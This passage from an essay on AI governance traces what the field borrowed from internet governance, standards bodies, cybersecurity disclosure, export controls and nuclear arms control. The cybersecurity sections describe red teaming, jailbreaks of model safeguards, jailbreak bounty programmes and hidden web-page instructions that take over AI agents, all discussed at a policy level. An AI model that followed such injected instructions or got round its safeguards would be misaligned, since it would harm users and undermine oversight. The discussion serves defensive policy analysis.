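The ratings are Nye's own judgements, and they are not entirely consistent with his text, which describes compliance with the laws of war as mixed. In the first row, names and standards, states have the least control, yet the rules are the most coherent and the most widely obeyed. Nye attributed this to the benefit everyone gets from being connected, and he knew of no state that had found it worthwhile to break away.

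He argued that a single treaty for all of cyberspace could do harm. If issues are handled separately, China and the United States can trade online even though they disagree about censorship, and small groups of countries can try out rules that others may adopt later. Raymond (2016), in *Managing Decentralized Cyber Governance*, was less comfortable with this, because nothing guarantees that such a complex will keep the internet stable as it develops.

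Nye did not expect self-government to work everywhere. The economist Elinor Ostrom had shown that communities can manage a shared resource, such as a fishery or pasture, without a government in charge. Nye thought the conditions she identified for this were weak in much of cyberspace, because it has a vast number of users and changes in ways that nobody understands well. AI has both of these features too.

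### Standards for AI

In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon, a researcher affiliated with GovAI, proposed using existing standards bodies to govern AI. He concentrated on two. One was a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which had published some 3,000 standards, including the JPEG image format. The other was the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), known for its Wi-Fi and Ethernet standards. Cihon thought agreed standards could build trust between rival laboratories, because a laboratory that publicly commits to one reveals something about its practices without revealing its research.

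Cihon found that standards work at the time was mostly about market efficiency at ISO and ethics at IEEE, and that the leading AI laboratories were conspicuously absent from it. Five years later, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) repeated his description of that work.

He cites the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal for his most useful distinction. Some standards need almost no enforcement. Suppose two companies each earn 10 if they use the same data format and 2 if they use different ones. Each wants to match the other, and once they use the same one, neither has a reason to change.

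A safety rule, by contrast, gives each company a reason to ignore it. Suppose that following the rule costs a company 3, and that each company that follows it makes the industry safer, which is worth 2 to both. If both follow the rule, each gains 1. If only one follows it, that company loses 1 and its rival gains 2. Each does better by ignoring the rule whatever the other does, so both ignore it and gain nothing, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. To change the outcome, customers or regulators would have to make compliance worth over 1 more to each company. Customers could, for example, refuse to buy from firms that have not passed an audit.

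This is the main reason to doubt that the internet's success will carry over to AI safety. The internet's own history supports this doubt. In 2000 the IETF recommended that network operators block outgoing traffic with forged return addresses, which attackers use to flood other people's computers. Blocking it costs the operator money and mostly protects others, and many operators failed to do it for years. The same open, expert process produced the successful standards, so the difference probably lay in the incentives.

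Some AI standards are self-enforcing. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common method for connecting AI models to outside software and data. OpenAI, a competitor, adopted it within months. Neither company needed outside enforcement, because tools that work with every model are more useful to everyone.

Cihon did find a safety-like standard that had spread widely, ISO 14001, which covers how organisations manage their environmental effects. By 2017 organisations in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates for it. Certification could cost more than $100,000 per site, but it improved a firm's reputation with regulators. Cihon acknowledged that the standard had not solved the larger environmental problems. He also expected incentives to be weaker the further a standard was from anything a customer buys, so he thought a safety standard for basic AI research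 was unlikely without a concerted effort by researchers.

Cihon's paper is a clear case of borrowing, though mostly from research on industrial and environmental standards rather than on the internet.

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, with equal numbers of board seats for companies and non-profits. It publishes recommended practices rather than formal standards. Cihon suggested that it connect AI researchers with the standards bodies.

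Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It said it had found no sign that the Partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically, a complaint that critics of multistakeholder internet governance would have recognised. Nye had included the same group, then called Access, in his map of cyber governance, so at least one organisation brought direct experience of the internet disputes to AI. The Partnership's multistakeholder structure is weaker evidence of borrowing, because other industries already had such structures, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and paper.

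The IETF's consensus mattered because a company that ignored an internet standard risked selling equipment that didn't work with anyone else's. The Partnership's advice carries no such risk for companies that ignore it, so they can go on selling their models as before.

### One institution or many?

Cihon then joined Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, to ask whether the world needs a central organisation for AI. Their paper, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), draws six considerations from the history of other international bodies.

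| Consideration | Effect on the case for a central body | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| **Political power** | For | Environmental negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of conflict with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules |
| **Efficiency and participation** | For | Hundreds of environmental agreements strain poorer countries, which must send people to many meetings |
| **Slowness and brittleness** | Against | 19 countries agreed tariff cuts in 8 months in 1947, but 125 parties needed 91 months from 1986 |
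| **Breadth against depth** | Against | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| **Forum shopping** | Depends on design | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to bodies that suited them, while campaigners left a stalled forum and won a ban on landmines |
| **Policy coordination** | Depends on design | Separate trade agreements eventually merged into the WTO, but this took decades |

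The history of hydrofluorocarbons may be the strongest argument for a central body. The treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged industry to use these gases in place of ozone-depleting chemicals, although they are potent greenhouse gases, and for decades no body had the authority to resolve the conflict. AI could produce similar conflicts, because a rule about computing power would affect nearly every use of the technology.

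Cihon and colleagues also had reason to expect slow talks. Negotiations over new technologies tend to take longer when a few states have much more at stake than others, or when companies know much more than governments, and both are true of AI. One attempt had already stalled at the G7, where the United States blocked an international panel on AI that Canada and France had proposed in 2018. The negotiations then moved to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

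They concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that a bad one would be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to replace. In the meantime, they wanted researchers to monitor whether existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate, and fill the gaps between them. Monitoring is sensible, but it does little to help a government that has to decide before the results are in. The paper explicitly borrows from earlier research, citing Nye's study and another on internet governance, although most of its examples come from trade and the environment.

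### Vermeer's four technologies

Michael Vermeer's 2024 RAND report compared AI with four earlier technologies. He picked them partly because influential people were already proposing them as models.

| Technology | Serious risks? | Dual-use? | Hard for newcomers to develop? | Equipment or materials that governments can control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Internet** | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
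| **Encryption** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Genetic engineering** | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The "No" entry for risks refers to the internet's early years, since Vermeer accepts that serious dangers appeared later. The "No" for genetic engineering's dual use refers to the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, and he deliberately left biological weapons out of the comparison.

He drew three lessons from these histories. The first is that rules last only while the people involved agree on the norms behind them. Biologists agreed at Asilomar about a fairly narrow question of laboratory safety, but later disputes about the ethics of editing human embryos were much harder to settle. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes. His work breached Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. The second lesson is that governments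 can control physical things more easily than knowledge or software, as the failure of American export controls on encryption showed. The third is that companies and governments have to work together.

The American government's handling of the early internet is Vermeer's best example of such cooperation. The government paid for the early research and was an important first customer, but left engineers free to design the technology. In the 1980s the National Science Foundation told its regional networks to find commercial customers, and by 1995 it had handed its main network over to private firms.

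Vermeer matched these models to three possible futures:

- If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track, something like the nuclear system may suit it, including an IAEA for AI.
- If AI poses minimal risks, governments could follow the internet model by funding promising research and leaving most rules to private bodies that work by consensus. They might still need to step in over privacy or biased decisions.
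- If AI is dangerous but easy to build, the cooperation between scientists and public bodies in genetic engineering is a better guide than the attempt to control encryption.

Vermeer was sceptical of people who want to apply the internet model more widely. In 2023 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published a joint statement arguing that openness and broad access were the best way to make AI safe. Vermeer replied that the statement's supporters still had to explain how openness would deal with severe risks, or with rivals who don't share the internet pioneers' values.

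Vermeer's scheme is helpful if officials can tell which future they are in. That would have been hard with the internet, because its risks looked small when its basic design was still easy to change. Vermeer connects this problem with Collingridge's dilemma and suggests that a different design for domain names might have made censorship harder. General-purpose AI adds another difficulty, because the same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on who uses it.

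### The United Nations returns to the question

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly completed its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, where governments had argued over ICANN. The Assembly made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, but the forum still can't issue binding rules.

By then the UN had also set up two bodies for AI. Governments had promised both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, which also covers internet governance, so the same diplomats were dealing with the two subjects together. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts, who write an annual report on the evidence without prescribing policy. It scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI.

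The dialogue resembles the Internet Governance Forum in that governments, companies and civil society can all discuss problems there, but none of them has to act on what they hear. The panel is more like the UN's climate panel. In terms of the six considerations, the UN chose breadth over depth. Even so, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only Paraguay and the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, voted against.

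## Cybersecurity research and policy

Nye compared internet issues and found that the rules on sabotage and espionage were among the weakest. While governments argued, security specialists developed their own methods for finding and fixing weaknesses in computer systems, and AI researchers deliberately borrowed these methods. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) recommended identifying good practices in fields such as computer security and applying them to AI, as one of its four main recommendations. Its co-authors included two people from Endgame, a security company, and one from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group with long experience of disputes over software.

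### Reporting a flaw

Somebody who finds a flaw in a popular program has an awkward choice. Publishing it tells attackers how to break in, but keeping quiet leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it. In the 1990s some researchers posted full details on public mailing lists because companies had ignored their private reports. Most now follow a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

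1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the program's maker.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a fix, or "patch". If the flaw affects several companies' products, a coordinator such as the emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon can alert them all.
3. The maker releases the patch, and the finder publishes an account of the flaw.
4. If a deadline passes without a patch, the finder may publish anyway.

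The Carnegie Mellon team normally waits 45 days, compared with 90 for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software.

The deadline matters because the company pays for the patch while its customers suffer most of the harm from a flaw. Nye (2011) added in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* that companies have a financial reason to hide break-ins, since the news can frighten customers and investors. There is some evidence that publicity speeds up patching. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public.

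Bug bounties reward people for reporting a flaw to the company instead of selling it. Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, offered them in 1995. In 2016 the Pentagon invited hackers to test its public websites and paid them about $75,000 for 138 flaws, or about $540 each. The defence secretary, Ashton Carter, estimated that an outside firm would have charged over $1 million. But a bounty of a few hundred dollars won't tempt someone who can sell a valuable flaw to criminals or a spy agency, so bounties work best on people who already prefer to stay within the law.

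### Red teams

In American war games during the Cold War, the "red team" played the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists adopted the name for people who attack an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses before real attackers do.

A red team is useful only if its sponsor is willing to let it win. In a large American military exercise in 2002, a retired Marine general commanding the enemy side used unconventional tactics to sink more than a dozen American ships. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do next, and he gave up his command in protest.

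AI companies adopted the practice quickly. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. That August, about 2,200 people tried to make models from eight companies misbehave at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas.

The American government's definition of AI red teaming probably came from AI governance research. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), whose main authors again included Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, defined a red team exercise as a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". The next sentences of the two definitions are also similar. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

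Red teaming became less precise when it moved from cybersecurity to AI. A red team attacking a computer network either gets in or doesn't, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. In a 2024 paper, Michael Feffer and colleagues found that AI companies used "red teaming" for very different activities, with little agreement on what to test, who should test it or what to publish. They warned that red teaming could become "security theater", which reassures the public without making anything safer.

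### What the two reports proposed

The 2018 and 2020 reports named most of their borrowings openly:

| Security practice | Brundage and colleagues | *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* |
|---|---|---|
| **Red teaming** | Developers should use it extensively, for safety as well as security | Specialists from different companies should form a community and share methods |
| **Private disclosure** | Researchers should consider a confidential way to report flaws in AI systems | Bounty programmes need rules on when to publish what people find |
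| **Bug bounties** | Companies or outside funders could pay for reports of flaws specific to AI | Developers should try paying for reports of bias and safety problems |
| **Sharing information about attacks** | Developers could share dangerous capabilities only with organisations they trust | Developers should report incidents, anonymously if necessary |
| **Secure hardware** | Chips might prevent people from copying a model, or record how they use it | Researchers should develop security features for AI chips |

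Both reports warned about these transfers. Brundage and colleagues asked what would count as "patching" an AI system. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* called the analogy with software flaws imperfect and noted that AI researchers had no settled custom for handling newly discovered flaws. It also suggested paying people who reported a flaw even if nobody could fix it, because users would at least know about it.

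Twitter tried a bias bounty in 2021. It paid the $3,500 first prize to a graduate student who showed that the company's photo-cropping software favoured younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned faces.

### When there is no patch

Others, including Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought AI researchers were borrowing too freely from computer security. They examined the argument over the staged release of GPT-2, which OpenAI called "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using a term from that field. OpenAI's critics also appealed to security practice. One of the Brown University graduates who reproduced the model told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, so OpenAI's delay was too long. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, cited security research to justify releasing his company's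 own model at once.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that these lessons might not apply:

1. Publishing a dangerous result can help both attackers and defenders, so its effect on security depends on who gains more.
2. Attackers gain little if they would have made the discovery anyway, or if they couldn't use it. Publication helps most those who are skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it.
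3. Defenders gain most if they didn't already know about the danger, a good fix exists, and the fix can spread cheaply.
4. Software flaws often meet these conditions. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves.
5. Many harmful uses of AI take advantage of ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive over the telephone. Recognising people by their voices is useful, and no software update can replace it.
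6. Publishing AI research is therefore more likely to reduce security than publishing a software flaw.

Whether publishing a weakness reduces the damage depends on whether it can be patched, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose attackers do $1 million of damage a month while a weakness is secret and $5 million a month once it is public. A year of secrecy would cost $12 million. Publication would cost $5 million if it led to a patch after one month, but $60 million over a year if no patch were possible.

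Software that detects artificial speech could be a partial patch. But attackers can adapt to it, and checking every telephone call would be expensive and intrusive.

Shevlane and Dafoe also described a disagreement about disclosure between people from two fields. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a weakness in the master-key systems that many buildings use. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, building by building. Blaze had followed the custom of publishing weaknesses in computer security, where flaws are easy to fix.

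Scholars of computer security already knew that disclosure doesn't always help. In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire explained why open-source programmers gain from publishing their code while an army gains nothing from publishing the location of its landmines. Shevlane and Dafoe cited him, and took the idea of an offence–defence balance from Jervis and from Dafoe's earlier paper with Garfinkel.

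Their conclusion was tentative, and they considered only security, leaving out benefits such as faster science and outside scrutiny of laboratories. More debatably, they told scientists to ignore the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead what they would want the whole field to do. This is sensible advice for a conference or a funder that can set rules for everyone, but it may achieve little for a single laboratory, as Szilard discovered when the French physicists published anyway.

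### Disclosing AI flaws in 2025 and 2026

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about the harm people can do with AI, but a flaw in a model's own safeguards is closer to a software flaw. The best-known kind is a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets a model to break its safety rules. A company that runs a model on its own computers can retrain it or add a filter, although a filter that stops one wording may miss another. Neither fix changes copies that people have already downloaded.

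In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a new set of filters in a test with eight levels. Four people got through all eight within a week, and the company paid out $55,000. That May it offered up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on many different dangerous questions.

The most detailed proposal came in March 2025 from Shayne Longpre and a large group of AI and security researchers, in the paper "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough". They wanted a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and a promise from companies not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith. They also wanted a shared centre to pass each report to everyone affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. They explicitly based these ideas on software security.

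In March 2026 OpenAI opened a bounty programme for safety problems that do not count as ordinary security flaws, such as hidden instructions on a web page that take over an AI agent. It asked that such attacks work at least half the time. Software flaws can also be intermittent, but a model may respond differently to the same words, so the finder has to show both that a problem exists and how often it occurs.

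These programmes involve more people than a company's own red team, but the company still decides which problems qualify. Anthropic's 2025 bounties, for example, would have paid nothing to someone who found that a model gave worse advice to poor people.

AI also challenges the older system for disclosing software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used programs. It gave selected companies and open-source groups access to the model so they could start fixing the flaws. Brundage and colleagues had suggested a similar approach, in which dangerous capabilities are shared with trusted organisations. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch at the time, so Anthropic withheld the details. The case for disclosure depends on defenders being able to fix flaws soon after learning of them. If AI finds flaws much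 faster than people can repair them, a 90-day disclosure deadline could expose users who would have been safer with a longer one.

### Controls on code

Governments have also tried to stop dangerous software from crossing borders. Until the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, as a weapon that needed an export licence. Companies could usually export encryption programs only if the secret key was no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit key in eight days using borrowed computers.

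Export controls on encryption were hard to enforce because code is a form of writing. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which anyone could legally export. In 1999, in a case supported by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a federal appeals court ruled that encryption code was protected speech, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000, the government abandoned most of the restrictions.

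Vermeer treats this history as a warning about controlling software, but the controls also did lasting harm to defenders. Many programs kept the weak "export" versions of encryption long after anyone needed them. In 2015, fifteen years after the government relaxed the rules, researchers found that attackers could trick some browsers and websites into using these versions.

A second attempt had a more sympathetic purpose, which was to restrict European companies' sales of spying software to governments that used it against dissidents. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls, added systems for operating "intrusion software" and technology for developing it to its control list. But security researchers need much of the same technical knowledge to explain a flaw to the company that has to fix it.

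The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, nearly all hostile. Google said it might need thousands of licences, even for some emails between its staff in different countries. HP stopped sponsoring a bug-finding contest in Tokyo that autumn because of the legal uncertainty. In 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyberattacks, and the American rule took effect only in 2022.

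When members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added export controls on intrusion software in 2013, they described the technology and largely overlooked who used it and why. A similar rule for AI could easily restrict red teams, because a report showing that a model is dangerous may contain the dangerous material. Officials could avoid this with an exemption like the one Wassenaar members added in 2017 for vulnerability disclosure and incident response, but they would have to write it before the rule took effect.

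In January 2025, the Commerce Department again applied export controls to intangible goods, with a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced AI models. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download. This avoided another fight over published code, but it also meant that a developer could avoid the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

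### An earlier borrower from nuclear strategy

Cyber strategists turned to nuclear history well before most AI governance researchers did. In 2011, Nye judged that thinking about cyber conflict was roughly as developed as nuclear strategy had been by 1950. He did not expect the same strategies to work, because a major nuclear war could return humanity to the Stone Age, while losing the internet might return the economy to the 1990s. Cyberattacks can also do small amounts of damage, and individuals can take part in them cheaply.

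Nye was more interested in how governments learn. In 1946 Brodie and his colleagues assumed that atomic bombs would be scarce, but within a decade the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile had made much of their strategy obsolete. Later strategists had no experience of nuclear war, as Adler also noted, and produced elaborate calculations that officials came to treat as descriptions of reality. In 2011, cyber strategists had plenty of evidence about crime and spying but none about a full cyberwar between states.

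In *Cyber Threats, Nuclear Analogies?*, Harvard security scholar Steven Miller tested four nuclear ideas one at a time. The chapter appeared in a 2017 Carnegie Endowment book of fourteen historical analogies.

| Nuclear idea | Why it fits cyberspace badly | What might still work |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterrence** | Attackers are numerous and hard to identify, and the damage they would suffer in return is uncertain | Threats of conventional force, and economic ties that make an attack costly for the attacker |
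| **Damage limitation** | Attackers can use other people's computers and give no visible warning, so striking first achieves little | Isolating vital systems, keeping spares and recovering quickly |
| **Arms control** | Inspectors have little to count or verify, and many attackers are not states | Emergency communication and agreements between small groups of countries |
| **Non-proliferation** | The technology is already everywhere, and no scarce material controls access to it | Very little |

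Deterrence was the most popular of these ideas in Washington. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described it as a foundation of the Pentagon's 2015 cyber strategy, but objected that no single cyber weapon is destructive or reliable enough to frighten a government as a nuclear weapon does. CISAC's *The flawed analogy between nuclear and cyber deterrence* recommended comparisons with other revolutionary military technologies as well. Shevlane and Dafoe later similarly advised AI researchers to draw on several fields instead of one.

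Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, thought the nuclear comparison set the wrong standard for deterring cyberattacks. Nuclear deterrence has to prevent every attack, but governments expect some cyberattacks and can be satisfied with fewer. They also don't always need to know who an attacker is to deter them, because strong defences can make an attack pointless for anyone, and a country that trades heavily with its target will hurt itself by attacking.

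These doubts apply to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because most of the threats Hendrycks and colleagues describe are cyberattacks. An attack that a rival can repair in a week is a weak deterrent, and Nye's lower standard doesn't help, because a single successful project could be enough to give one country superintelligence. Miller's objection to non-proliferation is weaker for AI because training a leading model, unlike writing malicious software, takes scarce chips. But the objection applies in full to a trained model once somebody has copied it.

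Hatz's view that nuclear comparisons are useful even where they fail is close to Nye's. His warnings were published years before AI researchers began writing about treaties and inspections, but the resemblance doesn't show that she took her view from him.

### Norms for states

In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under these norms, a state in peacetime should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let people use its territory for wrongful cyberattacks. Another norm encourages states to support responsible reporting of software flaws, a practice that hackers and companies had already developed.

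The General Assembly endorsed the norms that December. In the same month, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. A norm can still be useful after a violation, because other governments can cite it as an agreed standard when they object, but the norms imposed no penalty for this attack. In 2017 the next group of experts failed to agree on a report, partly because its members disagreed about how the law of self-defence applies to cyberattacks.

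Binding agreements face two obstacles besides the shortage of things to count. First, governments disagree about what an attack is. Russia had wanted a treaty on "information security" since before 2001, but American officials feared that it would help governments justify censorship. As Nye put it, Americans see Twitter and YouTube as matters of personal freedom, while officials in Beijing or Tehran see them as instruments of attack. Second, governments find cyber operations useful. Nye thought China had little reason to give up industrial espionage while it gained far more from it than it lost.

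He advised governments to start with threats from third parties, as the superpowers had done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The main binding treaties on cyberspace fit this advice, since they deal with crime. They are the Budapest Convention of 2001, which Russia and China refused to join, and a United Nations convention that the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Security researchers revived the complaint about Wassenaar when they warned that governments could use the newer treaty to prosecute people who look for security flaws in good faith.

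For AI, Nye's advice would mean seeking agreement on criminals and terrorists who misuse models before trying to limit what governments build. The United States and China could both gain from such an agreement, and neither would have to let inspectors into its most important laboratories. But it would do nothing about a race between the two governments.

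## What the founding texts cited and what they left out

Newcomers to AI governance could have found many of the older works discussed so far through two documents from the summer of 2018. Zwetsloot finished the first version of his syllabus on AI and international security in July, and Dafoe's agenda followed in August. Both came from the Oxford group and people close to it, so neither shows what researchers on algorithmic bias were reading.

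### The syllabus

Zwetsloot wrote his syllabus for AI researchers curious about international relations, international relations scholars moving into AI, and people new to both. It begins with AI forecasts and particular countries' strategies, then covers six strategic concepts: bargaining, verification, communication, deterrence, the offence–defence balance, and norms and institutions. The rest applies these concepts to arms control, technology races, comparisons between AI and other technologies, and governments' past attempts to harness technology.

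Zwetsloot's reading list includes Schelling and Halperin on arms control, Jervis on the security dilemma, Glaser and Kaufmann on the offence–defence balance, a working paper by Coe and Vaynman, and Adler on experts. Almost none of the theoretical readings mention AI, and Zwetsloot told readers they would sometimes have to use their imagination. So at least some of the arms control theory in AI governance came from a deliberate course of reading.

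One entry in Zwetsloot's syllabus is a history of American debates in the early 1960s about attacking China's nuclear programme. Zwetsloot included it because fear of a rival's future AI might tempt a government to strike early. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues used the same episode as a precedent for sabotage, though they may have found it elsewhere.

He was wary of loose comparisons. He thought that comparing AI to electricity was too abstract to be much use, but that a researcher might learn something by comparing the verification problems of one AI application with those of biotechnology. He also assigned readings on how analogies mislead people.

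### Counting the references

The table sorts the works in the two documents by field and counts each work once. It leaves out the syllabus's footnotes and the agenda's bare links to web pages. The figures are approximate because many works fit more than one row. Geist and Lohn's paper on AI and nuclear war, for example, could count as nuclear strategy or as AI policy.

| Field | Zwetsloot's syllabus | Dafoe's agenda |
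|---|---|---|
| **International relations, strategy and arms control** | 71 | 6 |
| **AI research, safety and forecasting** | 0 | 69 |
| **AI governance, policy and security** | 25 | 24 |
| **Economics, including labour** | 16 | 19 |
| **Cybersecurity and cryptography** | 9 | 7 |
| **Biotechnology** | 5 | 0 |
| **History of technology, science policy and STS** | 3 | 5 |
| **Accidents and safety engineering** | 0 | 4 |
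| **Technology assessment** | 0 | 0 |
| **Other** | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | 130 | 135 |

Dafoe trained as an international relations scholar, but only about 4% of the works he cited come from that field, compared with 55% of Zwetsloot's. They were probably writing for different readers. Dafoe had to explain AI to social scientists, and he referred them to the syllabus for security. Zwetsloot taught strategy and assumed basic familiarity with AI. Counting the citations in only one of the two documents would give a misleading picture of what the group knew.

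The syllabus and the agenda cite little or no science and technology studies (STS). The syllabus includes an article from *Social Studies of Science*, a leading STS journal, on how nuclear testing changed seismology. The agenda cites no STS, not even Dafoe's own 2015 article on technological determinism. It also cites little on regulation. Under the heading "Public Opinion and Regulation", Dafoe cited only a history of what American intelligence knew about Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

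Both authors acknowledged gaps in their lists. Zwetsloot described his readings as "heavily skewed towards a Western perspective" and said he had largely left out economic competition, industrial policy and domestic politics. He hoped to fill these gaps later and asked for suggestions. Dafoe wrote that some of his topics were outside his expertise and invited specialists to review the neglected ones.

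He also urged the field to learn from political scientists and recruit them, "rather than trying to reinvent good governance", but the section with this advice cites no sources. Dafoe also mentioned an extensive literature on inequality and government and said that it should be reviewed, but named none of it there. He knew these literatures existed and thought they would help, but he had not yet borrowed anything specific from them.

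### What published studies measure

A reference list can't show how much of each cited work an author absorbed. Partly for this reason, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship rather than citations, which it calls noisy and imperfect signals of how researchers receive ideas. One of its networks places authors closer together the more papers they have written with each other, and the other places papers closer together when they share authors.

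Co-authorship is good evidence that two people have engaged with each other's ideas, but mapping it cannot reveal a debt to an older field whose members never wrote about AI. Thomas Schelling, for example, died in 2016 and is unlikely to appear on any map of AI co-authors.

*AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) analyses publications in Web of Science, a database of academic literature. The central keywords in its network are education, ethics and ChatGPT, which don't reflect the reading some of the field's founders had done on missile treaties. One reason is that ChatGPT came out four years after the agenda. Another is that the database concentrates on journals, conference papers and books, whereas the agenda was an institute's report and the syllabus was an online document.

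### Earlier work on computers and arms control

In 1987, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published *Arms and Artificial Intelligence*, a book edited by the physicist Allan Din on the use of advanced computing in both weapons and arms control. Zwetsloot later introduced his syllabus readings on arms control for AI by remarking that people had not yet done much thinking about it. The syllabus lists two SIPRI reports on autonomous weapons from 2016 and 2017 but not the 1987 book. Dafoe didn't cite the book either, although he asked whether AI could help monitor compliance with agreements.

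American computer scientists had begun to organise even earlier. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility grew out of discussions at a Xerox laboratory in California in 1981, largely about the danger that computer errors could start a nuclear war. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency announced Strategic Computing, a programme whose goals included a driverless vehicle, an AI assistant for pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, all members of the group, objected that such systems could behave badly in situations their designers had not anticipated, a limit they thought more research would not remove.

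Smith illustrated the problem with an incident from 1960, when an American radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon and the warning system reported a Soviet missile attack. The equipment had worked, but its designers had not allowed for the moon. Mathematicians can't prove that a program's specification fits the world, even when they can prove that the program meets that specification.

David Parnas, a software engineer, joined a Pentagon panel on computing for missile defence in 1985 and resigned within weeks. He gave his reasons in eight short essays, one of them about AI. Many AI programs of the time followed rules that programmers had derived from studying human experts. Parnas thought these rules tended to be incomplete and inconsistent, and that programmers learned how the rules behaved mainly by trial and error. There were no experts at fighting a nuclear missile war to study,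 and no way to practise one. Other advisers to the Pentagon replied that the software was feasible if designers made the parts of the system less dependent on each other. The Office of Technology Assessment later raised many of Parnas's doubts in its own study.

Dafoe's agenda contains a similar idea. It sets out a range of views on how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. One of the most pessimistic is that building a safe superintelligence is like attempting a moon landing without ever having done a test launch. For this comparison he cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than the critics of missile defence.

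Researchers in Germany developed "preventive arms control", which means limiting a military technology before armed forces deploy it. The usual example is the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed before such weapons were in wide use. The physicist Jürgen Altmann applied the idea to nanotechnology in a 2006 book. Under his method, researchers work out what is technically possible and how armed forces might use it, then judge those uses by their effects on arms control and the laws of war, on military stability, and on people and the environment. If the assessment is unfavourable, they propose limits and ways to verify them. The institute that carries out technology assessment for the German parliament had studied preventive arms control in the 1990s, so the idea already linked arms control and technology assessment, two fields that AI governance might have used.

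Altmann helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, with the computer scientist Noel Sharkey and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. They wanted governments to discuss banning autonomous weapons and keeping nuclear weapons off robots. The committee later joined other organisations in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Governments held informal talks on autonomous weapons from 2014 and began formal ones in 2017.

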